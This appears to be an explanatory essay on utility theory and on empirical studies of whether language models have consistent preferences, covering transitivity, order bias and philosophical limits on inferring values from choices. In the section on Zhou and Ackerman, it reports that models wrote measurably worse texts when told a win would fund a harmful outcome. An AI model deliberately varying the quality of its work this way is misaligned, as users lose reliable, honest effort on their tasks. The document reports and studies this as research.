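In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they tested only about 9,000.

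They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles the logit rule but uses normally distributed errors. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and both have a spread of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time.

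The fitted utilities are useful only if they predict choices that were not used to fit them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% of these choices. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers.

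Many of these comparisons are easy, though, because the outcomes range from trivial gifts to global disasters. Tversky found fewer intransitive answers when he spaced his gambles further apart, so a low rate of cycles on such a varied list is fairly weak evidence of transitive preferences.

Expected utility requires consistent choices between lotteries as well as a consistent ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each, and compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models with higher exam scores. This is encouraging, but the utility scale comes from how often the model changes its answer, not from points of indifference between lotteries, so a decision-maker could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still fail the test if its errors didn't follow the Thurstonian formula.

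Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in larger models "in a meaningful sense". They also trained linear formulas to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. The predictions were close to chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and nearly as good as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger model therefore contains information about its ranking, but this doesn't establish that it uses that information to choose, as an explicit maximiser would.

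### Testing the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models often violated the axioms when they answered immediately, but complied more when they wrote out their reasoning first, and this held across different sizes and developers. The researchers thought the immediate answers were too unreliable to support a utility function, so they estimated utilities only for reasoning models, mainly Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B.

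When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from one to the other when the sure amount equalled the gamble's average payoff. Its fitted utility for money was almost a straight line, and it weighted probabilities close to their true values. Always choosing the higher average payoff satisfies every axiom of expected utility. But a model may do this because it treats the question as arithmetic, and then the result is weak evidence of how it would choose between outcomes with no obvious price.

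*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models without letting them reason first. Each question offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model consistently favoured portfolios with a higher return and a lower risk. The paper's text gives transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 means no cyclic preferences, but its results table includes a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

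Buchanan and Foster also fitted an expected-utility function, u(x) = x − βx², where x is the return in percent and a larger β means more risk aversion. For the seven models whose internal scores they could read, the function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over another. All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. With the fitted values, for example, Qwen 3 (14B) would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 14% and a standard deviation of 40% over one with 10% and 30%, while Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

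The models did much worse on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when C is added to the menu. This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing A and B with C inside the lotteries.

A decision-maker can satisfy either condition and violate the other. Someone who follows the logit rule but values lotteries by prospect theory keeps the same odds between two options on every menu but violates the independence axiom. If a traveller treats two identical buses as one option, adding the second bus halves the odds of taking the first bus instead of the train, even though the traveller's preferences between lotteries may satisfy every axiom.

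Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. On their scale, where 1 means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other didn't change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). If the effect were the same on every menu, the odds would have changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. None of the paper's six tests covers the independence axiom. Its completeness test checks only that the model answers with one of the listed letters, and its continuity test gradually changes a portfolio's return and risk instead of mixing lotteries.

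### Changing the order or the wording

Buchanan and Foster also had the models choose between two identical copies of a portfolio, labelled A and B, for each of 170 portfolios. A model with no bias towards either letter would choose each equally often and score 1, while a model that always chose the same letter would score 0. Ten of the 12 models scored below 0.3, and several scored almost exactly 0.

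This order bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide a choice between options that are nearly equal. Suppose being listed first adds 2 points to an option's score, and X is really better than Y by 1 point. The model chooses X by 3 points when X comes first, and Y by 1 point when Y comes first. Averaging X's advantage over the two orders, (3 − 1)/2, recovers the true difference of 1. Buchanan and Foster make this correction before testing transitivity, and Mazeika and colleagues similarly average choices over both orders. The consistency they report is therefore a property of the averaged preferences, and a user who asks only once may get an answer that doesn't match them.

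Mazeika and colleagues interpret a model's choosing "A" in both orders as indifference, expressed that way because the model has to pick a letter. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over the orders also made the utilities fit better. But the example is equally consistent with a small bonus for the first position, or with an inability to compare the car with amounts near $3,000. A small-improvement test would help, because if GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it couldn't be exactly indifferent at both amounts.

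Other changes mattered less. Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into six languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, although a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes allows many pairs with similar utilities to swap places.

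Moral choices were much less stable in Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each question described two wrongs, such as a physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, giving 21 pairs of principles. The researchers took the descriptions from an earlier study and used its ratings to sort them into six levels of severity. Each model judged every pair at each level in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

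They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and compared every set with three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every choice at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of changing rankings explains the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight decisive rankings. The 36 sets that fitted some ranking are far more than chance would produce, since random answers to 21 questions form a ranking of seven items only about one time in 400. The test is also strict because each set contains 35 triples. Even if only 1% of triples were cyclic, up to 35% of sets could fail the test. The result is therefore compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*.

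The effect of order is harder to justify. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the model's ranking or its pattern of violations. In one case, it moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

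They call this an aggregation artifact and reasonably warn against treating an average as the preference behind each answer. The average may still contain some information. Human raters judged the physical harms more severe than the acts of disloyalty at all six levels, so the models may have been responding partly to severity.

Tak and colleagues changed the context more drastically by telling Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid. It stopped gambling entirely even when told to act mildly afraid, while its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly. A model's choices can therefore be fairly consistent within a prompt although its utility function changes greatly between prompts.

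### Training models to be consistent

A developer could try to remove these inconsistencies during training. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes giving a model artificial choice problems, measuring how far its answers are from fitting any utility function, and adding this distance to the training loss. Nobody has to supply correct answers. The problems can include several descriptions of the same choice, so changing an answer because of the wording also counts as an inconsistency.

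Andrews describes three penalties. For stated probabilities, the penalty is a rate of guaranteed loss like those that Schervish and colleagues compared. For spending choices, the penalty is one minus Afriat's index. For investments under uncertainty, Andrews constructs a new measure, because Echenique and colleagues' e\* depends only on how the amounts rank by size. A slight change in a purchase usually leaves e\* unchanged, so e\* would often not show which way to adjust the model during training.

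The new measure is based on how many comparisons between nearly equal payoffs must be ignored for the choices to fit risk-averse expected utility. At a threshold t between 0 and 1, payoff a counts as larger than payoff b only if t·a > b. The index is the highest threshold at which the remaining comparisons are consistent with risk-averse expected utility. Andrews proves that the index equals 1 exactly when the choices fit, and that it varies continuously with positive payoffs.

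These results are mathematical, and *Revealed Rationality* reports no training experiment, so we don't yet know how well the penalties would work. Other researchers have trained models towards particular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk.

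Training a model only for consistency does not determine which utility function it ends up with. A model that always spent its whole budget on the same good would have a perfect Afriat index, even if that good was useless. Andrews treats the penalties as an addition to other training methods, because a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible aims.

### Do stated preferences motivate anything?

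Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models also follow their fitted utilities in open-ended answers. They asked, for example, which one painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still statements about hypothetical choices.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a more direct test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies and saving the lives of animals or of people of various religions and nationalities. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. These preferences were highly consistent by the standards of *Utility Engineering*.

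Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman gave the same model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

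In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, a better essay is a lottery with a higher chance of the promised outcome. If the fitted utilities motivated the models, and better writing took some effort, the texts written for high-utility outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 pairs of texts, of which the judges declared more than half to be ties. They ran the same kind of contest with three other changes to the prompt:

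| Comparison | Share of decided pairs won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A high-utility outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the texts in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for more effort improved the texts in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. In the reports on technical failures, asking for more effort added an average of 66 words, while a high-utility outcome added fewer than two.

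In checking other explanations, Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in essay quality. A promise to save 1,000 people led to no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

This is strong evidence against a large effect, although the confidence interval does not rule out a small one. The models might have doubted that the sponsor was real, but they did not ignore the promises altogether, because they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful. They might also have wanted to save either group of people and so written as well as they could both times, but that is hard to reconcile with how much the texts improved when the prompt asked for more effort.

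Stated preferences may still predict behaviour in other models or on other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and they cite an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and patterns of refusal. In that study, the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice and refusing requests are more like answering a preference question, because the model again has to favour one option over another. Writing a better essay to bring about a preferred outcome requires the preference to influence a task that doesn't mention it, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that it did.

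## What does a well-fitting utility function tell us?

A utility function can fit stated choices closely but have little influence on other behaviour. For example, some language models wrote no better essays when a better essay would bring about an outcome they ranked highly. A good fit can even be uninformative, because any behaviour fits some utility function if we describe outcomes in enough detail.

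### Outcomes that include what was given up

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home, though cultured to choose Rome over them. His preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

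The circle disappears if we count staying at home as two different outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice now always chooses the outcome with the higher utility. This seems fair, since he has a reason to see the two evenings at home differently. But the same trick works for Herb, an investor in Filipović's paper who wants only a high return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as separate outcomes.

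If we write the whole menu into the description of each outcome, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person chose from that menu and 0 to everything else. The person then maximises utility whatever they do, which is known as the triviality problem.

Redescribing outcomes can also reconcile the usual choices in the common-ratio problem with Independence. Let u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.7 and u(4,000) = 1, and suppose that winning nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 has a utility of −1. The certain 3,000 then has a higher expected utility than the 80% chance of 4,000 (0.7 against 0.6), and the 20% chance of 4,000 has a higher expected utility than the 25% chance of 3,000 (0.2 against 0.175).

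### Which descriptions to allow

Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Real cowardice might count as such a difference, but Herb's distinction wouldn't. We must then decide which preferences are rational before we can test whether someone is consistent, but many decision theorists want consistency to be the only standard of rationality. Some cases are also hard to judge, such as Filipović's example in which Maurice avoids staying at home only because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned them down.

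The philosopher James Dreier suggested a test that uses imaginary choices. Maurice can't really choose between mountaineering and "home, with no mountaineering on offer", but he can say which he would prefer. He ranks this version of home above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank it above mountaineering too. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have matching imaginary preferences and pass the test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that people with good reasons can also fail it. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but only because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She prefers mountaineering to home in any circumstances, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

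Mamou proposes including everything that matters to the person in the description from the start, and using a separate theory to determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović points out that Herb's comparisons do matter to Herb, and suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required only for some kinds of decision.

These are disputes about what rationality requires. For prediction, we only need to fix the descriptions before looking at the choices and use the same ones throughout. A new description is useful if it also predicts choices the person hasn't yet made. If cowardice explains Maurice's circle, for example, he should also be reluctant to stay at home when the alternative is a parachute jump. Herb's descriptions don't predict what he would choose from any menu he hasn't already faced.

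### Rebuilding the decision procedure

Even with the outcomes fixed, a utility function leaves out how the person decides. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with someone who can answer every question of the form "A or B?" and derive a utility function from the answers. MacIver, in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, argues that we can't always reverse the process.

Suppose a lottery is exactly as good as a one-third chance of the best outcome, and we have lost the person's answers but kept the ranges that the halving method produces. After ten steps, the range is roughly 0.3330 to 0.3340. If we stop there and declare the lottery equal to a one-third chance, we must say the same about a lottery equal to a 0.3335 chance, because its first ten ranges are identical, even though the person would have told the two apart. If we keep halving forever, we never reach an answer,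 which is the same problem as with the program that couldn't recognise exact ties.

MacIver concedes that the problem disappears if every utility is a fraction, because a search that tries all the fractions in turn will eventually find the exact value. But MacIver considers real numbers a better model of physical measurement.

The exact utility function determines every preference, so the theorem's only limitation is that ties cannot be recognised in a finite time. This matters little for a bounded decision-maker, because treating scores within 0.001 of each other as equal lowers the score of each choice by at most 0.001. A more serious problem is that calculation, habit and a simple rule can all produce the same ranking. As in Camara's trilemma, a consistent chooser may be following a simple substitute for an objective that is too hard to maximise.

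### One model, two sets of preferences

Knowing the procedure might not settle what the person prefers either. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant, who leans slightly towards the eggplant. The diner then notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which they have always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles.

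In a model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner gets only noisy impressions of how good each dish is and how the dishes rank. Noticing that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than Lanzhou noodles is a hint that they are very good, so the extra dish changes the choice. Aronowitz compares two ways of reading this model:

- On the structural reading, the diner's preferences are the fixed values behind the impressions. If Xi'an noodles had the higher value all along, leaning towards the eggplant was a mistake.
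- On the dispositional reading, which Aronowitz adapts from Thomas Icard, the diner's preferences are the tendency to form such impressions. The preferences themselves depend on the menu, and each choice expresses them correctly.

The formulas and predicted choices are the same for both diners. But the structural diner has consistent preferences and sometimes acts against them, while the dispositional diner always acts on inconsistent preferences.

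Aronowitz doubts that existing theory or evidence can decide between these readings. Decision theory describes an ideal agent by what it chooses and does not specify its inner parts. Finding a tidy list of values in a brain scan would count against the dispositional reading, but not finding one wouldn't refute the structural reading, because a brain could store values in many other forms. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases, and most people fall somewhere in between. If someone's choices are almost perfectly consistent, fixed values are the simplest explanation, and if their choices are wildly erratic, hidden values explain very little.

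This impasse can be partly resolved for some kinds of error. Aronowitz notes that random noise fades as a person takes more samples, while some biases remain. If the diner's choices settled on the same ranking across menus after longer thought, that would favour the view that the diner has fixed values.

### Separating values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They split a person into a utility function, which they call a reward function, and a "planner" that turns it into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, shortcuts and biases. They ask whether an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation can work out the two parts.

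Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer a decision-maker's utility function from behaviour alone. The behaviour also depends on the planner, the procedure that turns a utility function into behaviour. Any utility function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the utility function is.

A less artificial example uses the holiday lotteries and the logit rule with s = 0.03:

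| | Seaside | Weekend | Home | Score of L | Score of M | Error rule | Chance of choosing M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First account | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Usually picks the higher score | 73% |
| Second account | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.65 | Usually picks the lower score | 73% |

In the first account, the person loves the seaside and sometimes makes mistakes. In the second, they hate it and make mistakes most of the time. The accounts make the same prediction for every pair of lotteries, so observing more choices between lotteries cannot show which account is correct.

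The second account looks absurd, but it can't be rejected for being complicated, because it is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the utilities and the error rule adds very little to that length. Other absurd accounts are among the simplest possible. In one, the person values nothing and just behaves as they do. Another gives a utility of 1 to whatever the person does, which is the trick that made Herb consistent.

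Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible account would be longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine.

The main reply is that assumptions about errors can narrow the options. If people choose better options more often than worse ones, the second account is false. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but stress that observed behaviour alone can't supply such an assumption. The assumption can also be wrong. If we assume that all errors are random but the person has a consistent bias, we will mistake the bias for a preference. Some of the researchers they cite therefore estimate preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

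Their poker example shows how much an inference about someone's goals can depend on an assumption. Alice calls Bob's bet with a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. To find out which, we could watch what she does when she knows that Bob's hand is worse. She will call if she wants money and fold if she wants to flatter him. This test works only if we assume that she makes no mistake once she knows the cards.

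Someone who refuses a fair gamble may be cautious, or may misjudge large amounts, as in the model by Khaw and colleagues. The difference doesn't matter for predicting more choices of the same kind, but it matters to anyone trying to help. Showing the average payoffs would help someone who misjudges the amounts but might be unwelcome to someone who is cautious.

### A summary of choices or a state of mind?

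On a descriptive reading, a utility function only summarizes someone's preferences, so two functions that imply the same preferences are equivalent. Realists think utilities and degrees of belief are psychological states that help cause choices, so one account can be true and another false even if both fit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* points out that realists need to say when two accounts describe different psychological states and when they differ only in notation.

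Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that preferences that fit expected utility can also be represented using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give an example that replaces each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8. Someone with these degrees of belief could make exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser by combining them with utilities in a different way.

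According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda's solution is to treat as real only what all these accounts share, such as which of two events the person thinks more likely. They reply that this leaves too little. People decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would think longer about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. How much more likely one event seems helps to explain the difference, but a ranking of events by likelihood omits this. A similar argument applies to utilities, since people usually decide faster when one option seems much better.

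Meacham and Weisberg do not defend the idea that fitted utility functions reveal what is in people's heads. Describing a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk doesn't make it one. If Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his own preferences, the representation theorem would still assign him his old utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg also consider the weaker view that people nearly satisfy the axioms, and that the utilities of a nearby perfect maximiser are close to people's real desires. Chambers and Echenique's theorems address only whether such a function nearly matches people's preferences, not whether it matches their desires. Meacham and Weisberg object that "nearly" can be read so loosely that the view becomes trivial, and that it is interesting only if no equally simple theory does better. They think prospect theory and several other theories do better. That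 is less clear now, because McGranaghan and colleagues have since found that prospect theory greatly overpredicted the common-ratio preference in people's valuations. But the budget surveys don't suggest that expected utility fits most people closely either.

### Predicting new choices

A fitted function is most reliable for new combinations of familiar outcomes, such as different lotteries over the same three holidays, as long as the person roughly satisfies Independence. It gives no utility for a holiday that was never among the options. To extrapolate, we have to assume something about the function's shape, and functions that fit the familiar choices equally well can assign very different utilities to new outcomes.

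Take two common utility functions for money, 1 − e^(−x/50) and x^0.868. For each gamble, we can calculate the certain payment that is equally good:

| Gamble | With 1 − e^(−x/50) | With x^0.868 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% chance of £20 | £4.30 | £4.05 |
| 50% chance of £20 | £9.01 | £9.00 |
| 75% chance of £20 | £14.20 | £14.36 |
| 50% chance of £1 million | £34.66 | £450,000 |

The two functions' predictions differ by at most 30p for any chance of winning £20, so it would be hard to distinguish between them in an experiment with small prizes and slightly noisy answers. For the million-pound gamble, the predictions differ by almost £450,000. The person's choices over £20 can't show which prediction is right, and both may be wrong.

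People may also decide differently when more is at stake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes artificial systems that choose how precisely to calculate and spend more effort on important decisions. If people do the same, a function fitted to small choices partly describes shortcuts that they would drop for large ones. People also have little reason to correct a bad habit when the stakes are low, even if it would do much more harm when the stakes are high.

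A fitted utility function can also mispredict choices between familiar outcomes when the setting changes. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The saving and the drive are the same, so a function fitted to the grocery trips would wrongly predict that these people would make the drive for the computer.

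Deliberate influence can have a larger effect. Armstrong and Mindermann consider someone whose behaviour changes after another party manipulates them, such as with a misleading advert. The person's values may depend on whether they have seen the advert, and they may act on them correctly both times. Or their values may stay the same, and the advert makes them act against those values. An observer who has seen only ordinary shopping has no evidence about what the person will buy after seeing the advert, and even observing that purchase wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

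Testing a fitted function on a random sample of held-back choices guards against fitting noise, but these choices are of the same kind as those used to fit it. A better test of extrapolation is to hold back a whole category, such as all the choices with large prizes or all those made under time pressure. If the function predicted these choices well, that would be good evidence that it extrapolates to that level of stakes or pressure, and weaker evidence that it extrapolates to higher levels.
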